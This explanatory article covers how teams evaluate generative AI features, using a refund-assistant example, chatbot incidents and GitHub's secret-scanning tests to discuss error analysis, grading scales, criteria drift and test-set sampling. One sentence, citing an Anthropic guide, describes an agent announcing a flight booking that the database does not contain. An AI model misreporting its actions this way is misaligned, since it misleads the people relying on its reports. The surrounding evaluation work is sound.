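# Why it is hard to evaluate generative AI features and find their rare failures

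## What is being evaluated, and where tests fit in

A generative AI feature is a part of a product that uses a large language model (LLM) to generate its output. An LLM is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Common examples of these features are customer support assistants, tools that summarize documents, and coding agents, which write and run software over many steps. Evaluating such a feature means measuring whether it does its job and finding out how it goes wrong. Much of that work consists of evals, repeatable tests that each score one aspect of the feature's behavior on a set of inputs.

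Suppose an online retailer's support assistant handles 100,000 conversations about refunds a day, and in 1 of every 10,000 it promises a refund that the retailer's policy forbids. The assistant avoids this mistake 99.99% of the time, but still makes it about ten times a day, or about 3,650 times a year. The team behind the assistant has to judge whether it is good enough to keep running, and would also like to find the conversations where it made the mistake.

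### From a request to an answer

Suppose a customer writes to ask for a refund on a pair of boots that pinch. The boots were delivered 40 days ago, and the policy allows refunds for 30 days. Ordinary application code receives the message and assembles a longer text for the model. The text begins with the instructions, or prompt, which the team wrote in advance: be polite, follow the refund policy, pass difficult cases to a person. The code then adds data for this conversation, such as the order record and the policy paragraphs that a search returned. Engineers call this search "retrieval". The model generates either a reply or a request to use a tool, a function the team has made available, such as one that reads a delivery date or issues a payment. If the model requests a tool, the code runs it, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model generates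 a reply, which the code may check before the customer sees it.

A forbidden promise can start at any of these points. The search may return last year's policy. The prompt may stress keeping customers happy but leave out what to do when the policy disappoints them. The model may also generate the wrong sentence even when it receives the right policy and complete instructions.

Bad data seems to have caused a costly error at a Toronto car dealership. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, recounts a CBC News report that the dealership's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for his car, which was exactly what he still owed on it and about C$7,000 more than the dealership was willing to pay. A sales manager said the chatbot had mistaken the debt for the price after an employee's miscommunication. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *BMW Toronto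 AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), attributes the error to a malfunction of the AI system. If the manager's account is right, though, a stronger model given the same muddled figure might well have made the same offer.

To tell such causes apart, a team needs the trace. This is the full record of one interaction, including its messages, retrieved data, tool calls and outputs. With only the reply, the dealership would have seen a wrong number but not where it came from.

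### Why the same request can give different answers

At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). The software that runs the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most likely one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

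Even at temperature zero, a model often gives different answers to the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one model was sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

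The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text builds on that choice. The engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. Their better version was slower than the standard software, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a test on a smaller model.

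Repeatable output makes debugging easier, but it would do little about the forbidden promises, because customers hardly ever send the same conversation twice. They phrase things differently, and phrasing matters. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, reworded the instructions for a range of tasks without changing their meaning, and found that some models were much more sensitive to this than others. (Randomness also makes a feature's eval scores move from one run to the next.)

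### What an ordinary software test assumes

A conventional function that computes refunds might take a price of $40 and a restocking fee of 10% and return $36. Its test supplies those inputs and passes if the result is $36. Tests like this rely on the assumption, stated in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), that a specific input will consistently produce a specific, predictable output. Software testers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines whether a test passes, which here is the expected result of $36.

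No single sentence can serve as the stored answer for the boots, because thousands of different refusals would be fine. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in such systems as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query can produce different and equally acceptable responses, and that acceptability depends on the context and on who is asking. An exact comparison with a stored answer therefore rejects good refusals that are worded differently. A looser comparison that allows similar wording may accept "your order is eligible for a refund" because it closely resembles "your order is not eligible for a refund".

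For that reason, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) suggests methods that grade meaning, often with an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. That helps, but somebody still has to know the right verdict. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that the people who label outputs may not agree on what counts as correct, and that failures can be so rare and subtle that confidence may require millions of inputs.

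Ordinary tests still work for parts of a feature. The consultant Hamel Husain worked on Lucy, an assistant for real-estate agents made by the company Rechat. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) gives two examples of tests for it. When exactly one listing matches a request, the search must return exactly one, and no reply may contain the database's internal ID strings. Rechat has hundreds of such checks. Unlike conventional tests, these don't all have to pass. The pass rate the team accepts is a product decision that depends on which failures it can tolerate.

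### What a benchmark score leaves out

Companies that release models publish their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing general-purpose models. A high score doesn't show that a product using the model will work. For example, hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for engineers and product managers, describes an order-cancellation agent that has to select the correct order and wait until the cancellation has gone through before confirming it to the customer. A benchmark of graduate-level science questions gives little information about whether the agent will do either, since it doesn't involve the company's systems. The guide recommends using benchmarks to choose a promising model to start from, and after that using product evals, which test the whole feature on its own tasks. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes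 model-level from product-level evaluation, and counts the user interface and the context of use as part of the product.

A benchmark may also be a doubtful measure of the ability it is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About 27% relied at least partly on data chosen because it was easy to get. One example in the paper is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. It uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

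Some benchmarks come much closer to the refund assistant. In τ-bench, a model handles simulated customer-service conversations and can change bookings and issue refunds. But the model works with the benchmark's policies and tools, not the retailer's. An audit also found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues later used only the other 26.

### Helping users, and failing them

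Whether a feature helps its users and how it fails are separate questions. The first asks whether customers get their problem solved, and sooner than they would have otherwise. The second covers the feature's failure modes, which are the distinct ways it goes wrong, along with how often each occurs and how much harm it does. An assistant can be accurate but of little use, like one that correctly tells a customer an order has shipped but gives no tracking link. It can also help nearly everyone and still occasionally do serious damage.

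Suppose each conversation with the refund assistant saves $1 of staff time and each forbidden promise costs $200. The assistant then saves $100,000 a day and loses $2,000, so the retailer might reasonably keep it. But the calculation holds only if the number of bad conversations stays at ten a day and each costs no more than $200. An average would not reveal a change in either. Average customer satisfaction may even be misleading, since customers who have just been promised a refund are presumably quite satisfied.

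One such promise led to a legal claim. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected that argument and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including fees and interest. The case shows that a company can be held liable for its chatbot's answers, but it is poor evidence about language models because Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked.

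The mean success rate, the usual headline number, inherently obscures failures of this kind. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, it counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file alike. They propose a separate safety score, equal to 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the maximum severity is 1. If every forbidden promise by the refund assistant is treated as maximally severe, its score is 1 − 0.0001 × 1 = 0.9999. That still looks close to perfect, because multiplying probability by severity produces another average. Rabanser and colleagues leave the safety score out of their overall reliability figure for a related reason. They consider violations "a tail phenomenon" and argue that any worsening should count as a breach of a hard limit.

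They also ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the cleaned-up τ-bench. Newer models broke the rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for all of them. An LLM judge did the grading and there were only 26 tasks, so the results are a better guide to where to look for failures than to how often a real assistant would fail.

How many rare failures a team can accept depends a good deal on who sees the output first. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to a person who checks its work but unacceptable when it runs on its own. If the refund assistant only drafted replies for staff to approve, staff would catch some of the ten promises before they reached a customer.

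### The evaluation cycle

Teams work on both questions in a loop. They define good output, which for the refund assistant must at least follow the policy and explain the decision clearly. They choose inputs from stored or invented conversations to form a test set. They run the feature on each input, preferably several times, and keep the traces. Then they grade the results with code, people or an LLM judge.

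*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, describes an eval in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, that the refund was processed and was at most $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. An LLM judge grades empathy, clarity, and whether the reply is based on the policy the agent looked up. The guide warns against relying only on what the agent says, because it may announce that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The forbidden promise is the reverse case. The assistant makes it only in words, so if it never calls the payment tool, every database check will pass.

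Next the team finds out why cases failed and changes the prompt, the retrieval, the tools, the code or the model. It then needs to rerun all the evals, because fixing one failure can cause new ones. This happened on Lucy, and Husain compares the work to whack-a-mole. Anthropic keeps two sets of evals for this. Capability evals hold tasks that the feature still often fails, so their pass rate starts low. Regression evals hold tasks that it already handles, so their pass rate should stay near 100%, and a drop signals a regression, meaning that some change has made the feature worse.

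The steps so far are offline evaluation, which tests the new version on stored or invented inputs before any customer sees it. Online evaluation begins with release and measures the version while real users use it. Teams can monitor live conversations, collect feedback, or run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the outcomes. Cautious teams release to a small share of users first. Offline tests are repeatable and harm no users, but they create false confidence when the test set doesn't resemble real use. Online evaluation shows what users really do, but users encounter problems before the team learns of them, and live conversations have no reference answers to check the output against.

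Anthropic therefore advises combining methods, using the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which every layer has holes but one layer catches what slips through another. This works to the extent that the holes are in different places. For example, a customer who is promised money the AI isn't allowed to offer has no reason to complain that day. The complaint comes weeks later, when the money hasn't arrived, and probably goes to a different department. If the test set contains no similar conversation, testing misses the failure too. Once somebody connects the complaint to the trace, the conversation can be added to the test set and used to check the next version.

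## Deciding what counts as a good answer

Before a team can use a conversation as a test, someone has to decide whether the assistant handled it well. A team that agrees replies should be helpful and correct still has to decide what those words mean for refunds, how to check for them, and how many failures to accept.

### Four choices behind a score

In their study of product teams, van der Maden and colleagues separate four choices that are easy to confuse. A construct is the quality a team wants to know about, such as helpfulness. A measurement is a way of observing it, such as asking an expert or counting how many customers finish what they came to do. A metric is a measurement that produces a number, so an expert's written opinion is a measurement but not a metric. A criterion is the level the team will accept. For the refund assistant, the choices might look like this:

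| Choice | Following the policy | Explaining the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The assistant promises no refund that the policy forbids | The customer can tell what the retailer decided and why |
| Measurement | A refund specialist reads the trace next to the current policy | A reviewer looks for the decision and the reason in the reply |
| Metric | Share of conversations with a forbidden promise | Share of replies that contain both |
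| Criterion | At most 1 in 100,000 | At least 95% |

By this standard the assistant fails on policy, because it makes a forbidden promise ten times as often as the team accepts. The limit is a product decision, in which the retailer weighs the harm a forbidden promise causes against what it would take to prevent one.

Of the 19 practitioners in the study, 13 had trouble deciding what to measure or what level counted as good. One of them called a meeting about evaluation and found that the product managers and designers were talking about user experience while the AI engineers meant something else. The group settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's own documents support the answer, because people objected to it least. Groundedness would be a poor measure of whether an assistant follows the refund policy, because if the search returns last year's policy and the assistant applies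 it faithfully, the reply is grounded but wrong. The group also hadn't decided what score was good enough. When the practitioner asked what the team would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, the best answer was that it would monitor trends.

Some constructs are hard to observe. Google's NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast-style conversation between two artificial voices, and its team wanted the result to be entertaining. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Latent Space, Usama Bin Shafqat, who worked on the audio, said this was much harder to quantify than skill at mathematics. At first, the team listened to the output together and relied on its own taste. It later split entertainment into several factors and had raters score them on Likert scales, which have a few ordered steps, such as 1 to 5.

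Humor was even harder. Shafqat called it "super contextual", and the team didn't prompt for it directly. One of the funniest results came from a user who uploaded a paper about nothing but chicken, which the two voices discussed with great enthusiasm. Van der Maden and colleagues take the interview as evidence that pass/fail and Likert ratings were inadequate for judging entertainment. The interview supports only a weaker claim, because the remark about humor was about prompting and the team did use Likert ratings. But it does contain a good example of a measurement drifting away from what it was meant to measure. Much of the testing checked whether the audio followed the show format the team had designed. Shafqat's colleague Raiza Martin was confident the product would deliver that format well, but said she didn't know whether a given listener would like it.

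### Criteria that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that it is hard to settle the criteria for a good answer before starting to grade. They watched nine practitioners with experience building LLM products use a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

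The simple task supplied to participants required a model to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe each name in a sentence, without extracting hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass any in which most entries were proper nouns.

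The researchers called this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work those criteria out by grading. Participants disagreed even about what the ban on hashtags meant. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol and so suited only the second. Another participant twice gave an output a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. When asked at the end whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

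This was a small study of experienced developers doing one short task, so it can't show how common drift is or how long it lasts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift. They compare graders to courts, where new cases keep raising questions that earlier ones did not settle. Their argument relies on an analogy, but the analogy fits the refund assistant quite well.

A rule such as "Never promise a refund that the policy forbids" can leave out cases that few people would think of before seeing them. For example, a reply might say, "I've passed this to our refunds team, and you should see the money within five days." Strictly speaking, this only predicts a refund, but most customers would take it as a promise. If ten conversations a day contain a near-promise of this kind, counting them as failures doubles the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000, although the assistant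 hasn't changed. The team then has to regrade its old conversations before it can compare them with new ones.

### Learning, overfitting or noise

The reviewers who relaxed their rule about proper nouns may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the model happened to produce. The second possibility resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model matches its training examples so closely that it does badly on others.

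In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users to write criteria for three tasks in nutrition or algebra. Participants first wrote criteria from the prompt alone, then read three model outputs and added to or revised their criteria. Five LLMs did the same exercise.

Some changes look like learning. One dietitian added a rule against recommending paleo diets and carb cycling after an output suggested them to someone who wanted to lose weight. Other changes look more like imitation. When an output opened by saying whether a cereal was a good choice, an expert added a criterion that answers should do so, and people who saw bulleted lists began to require them. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was understandable before reading any outputs, but an average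 of 4.2 each afterwards. Criteria asking for follow-up questions to the patient fell from 2.6 to 0.6, though perhaps partly because the dietitians had already written those down. The LLMs stayed closest to the outputs and added no criteria about missing or mistaken content.

A third possibility is that graders are inconsistent. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, among other AI-generated ideas. On a scale from 0 to 10, one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before it could safely be called a real change of opinion. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed much the same.

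The researchers also used the first round of ratings to tune the system that selected the AI's ideas. The new selection seemed better until they corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed. Early research ideas are probably harder to judge than refund replies, but a support team could make the same mistake. If it adjusts a prompt based on last month's grades and this month's are higher, the reviewers may just have become more generous. Including some previously graded conversations in each new batch would help reveal this. To guard against overfitting, the support team can test a revised criterion on conversations that weren't used to revise it.

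Researchers disagree about whether to write detailed criteria before reading any output. Szymanski and colleagues advise having experts write criteria first, so that their professional standards come first, and then bringing them back to review outputs if the budget allows. In their hamel.dev guide, Husain and Shreya Shankar, the lead researcher on the EvalGen study, warn that if a detailed rubric is written too early, reviewers can become so busy checking its items that they overlook everything else. Their example is an assistant that passes refund requests to a person, exactly as the policy says. A reviewer might notice how frustrating customers find the process only after reading several conversations.

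Neither source reports an experiment comparing how many real problems each order catches. A mixture seems sensible for the refund assistant. The policy exists before the assistant does, so the retailer can write down at once which promises are forbidden. Husain and Shankar also allow early tests for constraints that are clear in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. For everything the policy doesn't cover, the reviewer can start without written criteria.

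### Error analysis, step by step

Error analysis starts without a preset list of failure modes. People read traces, note what went wrong and group the notes into failure modes. The method comes from qualitative social research, and the hamel.dev guide describes it.

1. **Sample traces.** The team collects a varied set of real conversations, or invents some if the product has no users yet.
2. **Write open notes.** Someone who knows the subject reads each trace and writes down whatever went wrong from the user's point of view, including problems that are not the model's fault. The reviewer leaves causes for later. If one mistake led to others, it is enough at first to note the earliest.
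3. **Group and count.** The reviewer sorts similar notes into failure modes and counts how many traces show each one.
4. **Repeat until new traces teach nothing.** Reading stops when further traces neither reveal a new failure mode nor change the definition of an existing one. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation.

Suppose the refund team does this with 100 conversations and writes 46 notes. In 21 conversations the assistant asked for an order number that the customer had already typed. In 14 it quoted the policy without applying it to the order, in 8 it transferred the customer without warning, and in 3 it got a delivery date wrong. The team now has a list of things to fix, which it made without first having to define a good answer.

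Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 30 traces by hand, from a pool of about 100, before using an AI agent, because the agent's early guesses can bias the reviewer. The agent can then search the rest of the pool for similar failures, while a person accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the reviewer is still learning after 100 traces, they should keep reading. These numbers are practitioners' advice, not experimental results, and the guide itself describes them as "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

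The stopping rule works well for common failures. A failure mode that affects 1 conversation in 10 will probably turn up several times in the first 30. The forbidden promise affects 1 in 10,000, so a random sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of containing it. A reviewer who follows the rule correctly will most likely reach saturation without seeing it. Saturation means that the next trace is unlikely to contain a new kind of failure, which depends on how often the remaining failures occur, not on how much harm they do. Fifty failure modes as rare as the forbidden promise could remain undiscovered, and together they would affect only 1 conversation in 200.

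Repeating the exercise helps, but slowly. The guide suggests reviewing at least 100 new traces in each cycle, which typically lasts two to four weeks. If the team reviewed 100 random traces every two weeks, it would take nearly four years, on average, to find the first forbidden promise.

Other parts of the procedure can also miss rare failures. An agent that searches for failures like those in the first 30 traces will mostly find more of the same, and the guide warns that classifiers favor problems they can already detect. Choosing a diverse sample helps if the rare failure occurs in unusual-looking conversations, but a forbidden promise can occur in an ordinary one. Noting only the earliest mistake in a conversation can also hide the promise. If the search returns an old policy and the assistant then promises a refund, the note may read "wrong policy retrieved" and never mention the promise.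 Even if the reviewer does record the promise, it enters the table with a count of 1, below the 21 repeated requests for an order number, so a team that fixes problems in order of frequency would get to it last.

Husain and Shankar recommend targeted searches for rare failures, and including some random traces in every batch to catch problems nobody has thought to search for. Error analysis is therefore a good way to learn what usually goes wrong, but a short list of failure modes is weak evidence that nothing worse exists.

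### Pass/fail or a scale

Once the team has a list of failure modes, it has to decide what grades reviewers may give. The hamel.dev guide recommends pass or fail over ratings from 1 to 5. Reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they often pick the middle to avoid a hard decision. A binary choice is quicker and forces them to define what is acceptable. To track gradual progress, a team can split a quality into several pass-or-fail checks, such as whether a reply contains each of five expected facts. It can also report the share of conversations that pass every check.

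Pass/fail grading also prevents high scores on other criteria from hiding a serious failure in the same reply. A reply that made a forbidden promise could score 5 for tone, 5 for clarity and 1 for following the policy, and still average a respectable 3.7.

A scale also takes more work to define than pass/fail. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for building scoring rules, argues that graded scoring requires users to find criteria in the outputs and also compare groups of outputs to learn what separates one score from the next. A five-point scale has four boundaries that can drift, while pass/fail has one.

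A practitioner working on legal document analysis told van der Maden and colleagues that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were of little use because they didn't show which of several specific failures had occurred. A longer scale doesn't fix this. Another practitioner complained of not knowing what to do about a score of 4.6 out of 10. Even when evaluators all give an answer the same score, they can have different reasons that the score doesn't show, as *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found. The remedy, whichever grades the team uses, is a written note or a separate check for each failure mode.

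A better argument for scales is that some qualities come in degrees. A designer of a creative writing assistant described to van der Maden and colleagues scoring each prompt, probably out of ten, on how convincingly it produced a character's voice, to find the best one. With pass/fail, many of the prompts might have tied. Splitting a quality into smaller checks works for expected facts, but it is hard to see what those checks would be for humor or a convincing voice. Shankar and colleagues likewise suggest that tracking variation in reply length may be more useful than setting a rigid word limit.

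The guide also argues that ratings from 1 to 5 require larger samples than two grades do to detect a difference, but that depends on how consistently graders use the scale. If they use it consistently, reducing it to two grades discards information, and the team may need more conversations to notice an improvement. If they don't, much of the extra detail is noise.

Shortening a scale may help somewhat. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared ratings from twelve people with ratings from six LLMs, and found that the two groups agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5 and least on one from 0 to 10. This supports choosing a short scale over a long one, but it doesn't show that pass/fail is better still. Grades on a short scale can also be inconsistent. When Zhang and colleagues had their researchers rate individual qualities on three- and four-point scales, the researchers' agreement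 with their own earlier ratings was moderate at best.

One participant in the EvalGen study disliked having a single tolerance for every check, because some criteria must always pass while others may sometimes fail. Pass/fail grades can still work if each check has its own threshold. The refund team, for example, allows a forbidden promise at most once in 100,000 times but requires a clear explanation at least 95% of the time. Pass/fail grades and success rates don't show how serious a failure was, so the reviewer should also note whether a forbidden promise was for $15 or $1,500.

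## Building a test set that resembles real use

The pass rate on a test set may not match the pass rate across the 100,000 conversations that the refund assistant has each day. How close the two are depends on where the team got its test inputs and how it chose among them.

### Where the inputs come from

Most teams start with cases that their own developers think of. These are quick to write, and the developer usually knows the right answer, but developers tend to imagine users who behave as they would. GitHub, which hosts software projects, had this problem when it built a tool that uses an LLM to find passwords left in customers' code. According to GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI*, the first version did reasonably well on hand-picked test cases, then failed badly in some early customers' projects because the model couldn't handle unusual file types and structures. GitHub added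 those customers' reports to its test cases and had GPT-4 write more cases based on alerts from public projects.

Recorded use contains the typos, missing order numbers and half-explained problems that developers leave out of the tests they write. The e-commerce company Shopify has an assistant called Sidekick that helps merchants run their online stores. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes how the team replaced its curated test sets with samples of real merchant conversations, which at least three product experts label. But recordings contain nothing from people who don't use the feature yet, and little about requests that users stopped making because the answers were never good.

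Synthetic cases, which a person or an LLM invents to fit a description, can fill only those gaps that somebody thought to describe. Public datasets are cheap and often large, but they come from another company's product, which has its own rules. A public collection of support chats might label a refund after 40 days as correct because that company allowed it.

### How sampling changes the score

Suppose the refund team has a month of recorded conversations and time to grade 300. If it picks them uniformly at random, their pass rate is a fair estimate of the pass rate in real use, but uncommon situations will hardly appear. If 1% of customers return something late and claim an exception, such as a hidden defect, the sample will contain about three of them.

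Stratified sampling divides the conversations into slices and draws a chosen number from each. Here the team takes 100 from each of three slices:

| Slice | Share of real use | Passed | Share × pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 90% | 98 of 100 | 88.2% |
| Late return | 9% | 90 of 100 | 8.1% |
| Late return, exception claimed | 1% | 60 of 100 | 0.6% |
| All | 100% | 248 of 300 (82.7%) | 96.9% |

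The plain average of 82.7% is too low because it treats the exception cases as a third of all conversations. Multiplying each slice's pass rate by its share of real use and adding the results gives 96.9%, which estimates how the assistant does in practice. The team also needs the separate pass rates, because if the rate for exceptions fell from 60% to 30%, the overall figure would drop by only 0.3 percentage points.

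A team can also pick conversations that users complained about. This finds failures quickly, but the hamel.dev guide points out that it misses problems users don't report. Those would include most forbidden promises. The team can correct for this only by also sampling conversations without complaints. Suppose 2% of conversations get a thumbs-down and half of those are failures, while a random sample of the other 98% has a failure rate of 3%. The overall failure rate is then 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.9%, and about three-quarters of the failures are in conversations without a thumbs-down.

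Reweighting requires knowing each slice's share of real use, and it assumes that the test conversations in each slice resemble the real ones. It can't correct for a slice with no test conversations. It also doesn't help much with the forbidden promise, which even a representative set of 1,000 conversations would probably miss. A team that worries about rare failures therefore needs a second test set of known failures and difficult cases. It should report the score on that set separately, because a pass rate on deliberately difficult cases doesn't estimate the pass rate in ordinary use.

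### How GitHub tested a filter for false alarms

GitHub's secret scanning flags strings in code that look like credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Some are placeholders or random identifiers, and developers waste time checking them. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* (2026), by two scientists at GitHub's owner, Microsoft, explains how a team tested an LLM-based system for removing these false alarms.

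The team first set the product goal, which was to reduce false alarms, and the limits that each version had to meet. Recall, the share of real credentials that the system still reports, could not drop by more than a set amount. There were also limits on delay, cost and reliability. Among the versions that met all of these limits, the team chose the one that removed the most false alarms.

To see why recall had to be a constraint, imagine 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are real and 400 are false. One version of the filter removes 380 of the false alerts and 60 of the real ones. Precision, the share of remaining alerts that are real, rises from 60% to 96%. But the filter has also hidden 60 leaked credentials, and one of those can do far more harm than an unnecessary alert.

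The team kept the test inputs as messy as real code. In a simplified example from GitHub, the value to be judged sits near another one named "example_token". That name sounds more like a secret, so the model may give a sensible explanation of the wrong value. A test set with only one candidate value in each example would never reveal this mistake. Similarly, if two items in an order arrived on different days, the refund assistant could apply one item's delivery date to the other, which a test set of single-item orders wouldn't catch.

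Labeling the alerts was harder. GitHub had records of which alerts developers had dismissed or resolved, but these did not reliably identify false alarms. A developer may resolve an alert because the credential was real and has since been replaced, because the company accepts the risk, or just to unblock other work. Suppose 300 of 1,000 resolved alerts were for real credentials. If the team labeled all 1,000 as false alarms, a perfect filter would appear to remove only 70% of them and would look worse than a dangerous filter that hid everything and scored 100%. The team advises finding out how each label came about and reviewing important or ambiguous groups by hand.

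Refund records have the same weakness. If staff avoid a dispute by paying a refund that should not have been promised, the database shows a refund paid and a case closed, just as it would for a correct refund.

GitHub used synthetic and public examples only as supplements. A list of credentials can test whether a model recognizes common formats, but not whether it can judge a value within real code. The team adapted outside examples to its task, checked labels that didn't fit its definition, and wrote new cases based on mistakes it had already seen, such as confusion over nearby values.

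The chosen version cut false alarms by 95% on the offline dataset and kept recall within the limit. The post doesn't give the recall figure or the dataset's size. According to the post, the result was enough evidence to begin an online experiment, but it doesn't prove how the system would behave in every production scenario.

Another result shows how much such a figure depends on the test set. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, from June 2026, reports a 75.76% cut, against a target of 65%, on alerts that customers had confirmed were false. Those labels are better than "resolved", but a test set containing only false alarms can't show whether the filter also hides real credentials. GitHub says detection stayed strong but gives no number. In *GitHub's model for secret detection*, from October 2026, Ozturkler and Fu reported that a context-aware classifier had raised "weighted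 acceptance" by 11.5% and cut the median scan time by 86%. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 95%.

### Inventing cases by crossing dimensions

If someone simply asks an LLM for test questions, the results tend to be generic and repetitive. The hamel.dev guide recommends starting from guesses about what might go wrong and choosing dimensions along which conversations vary. For the refund assistant, these might be:

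- Customer: first-time buyer, regular, business account
- Request: changed their mind, faulty item, parcel never arrived
- Complication: none, past the deadline, no order number, bought as a gift

Crossing them gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. The guide suggests writing about 20 combinations by hand to get to know the problem, then having an LLM produce more. Using a separate prompt to turn each combination into a message helps avoid repetitive phrasing. A regular customer who changed their mind after the deadline might write, "ive shopped here for years, cant you make an exception on the boots." The team then runs the messages through the whole feature and reads the traces.

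An LLM can also propose combinations directly. According to hamel.dev, these are more realistic but tend to miss rare scenarios, whereas generating every combination and filtering out the nonsensical ones keeps the rare ones. Even a full grid covers only the complications somebody listed, so it will miss a policy that changed between the purchase and the return if nobody thought of that. The grid also doesn't show how common each case is. Gifts make up a quarter of these 36 combinations even if only one in a thousand real requests involves a gift.

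### How far invented inputs are from real ones

Studies comparing invented questions with real ones have found large differences. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for students at Warsaw University of Technology. They used Google's NotebookLM to generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 questions by asking students what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical generated question asked, in a full and formal sentence, about the administrative requirements for registering for the following semester. Students wrote things like "Timetable?" About 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, which none of the generated questions covered.

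The researchers then tried three search setups and checked how often the right page was among the first five results. It was there for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions. Reweighting the topics wouldn't have closed the gap, because scores were also lower on the students' questions within six of the seven largest topics that the two sets shared. Always returning the five most requested pages would have matched the best setup on the students' questions.

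Kucia and Gawlik say the ranking of the setups was inverted, because the winner on generated questions scored 52.7% on the students' questions and another setup scored 54.5%. That is a difference of only three of the 165 student questions that could be scored, so it is better described as a tie. The practical conclusion still holds, because the setup that won on generated questions took eight times as long as the fastest one and was no more accurate for students. The real gap between generated and user questions may be smaller than the study suggests, since people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot.

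Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, avoided that problem by using search logs from the Danish National Encyclopedia. They wanted to know how often the encyclopedia's question-answering system needed an LLM to rework a query before searching, which is slow and expensive. They concluded that synthetic queries made this step look necessary more than 90% of the time, compared with 27.8% for real queries. The two figures don't seem to have been measured the same way, since a cheaper search already found sources for roughly 60% of one synthetic set.

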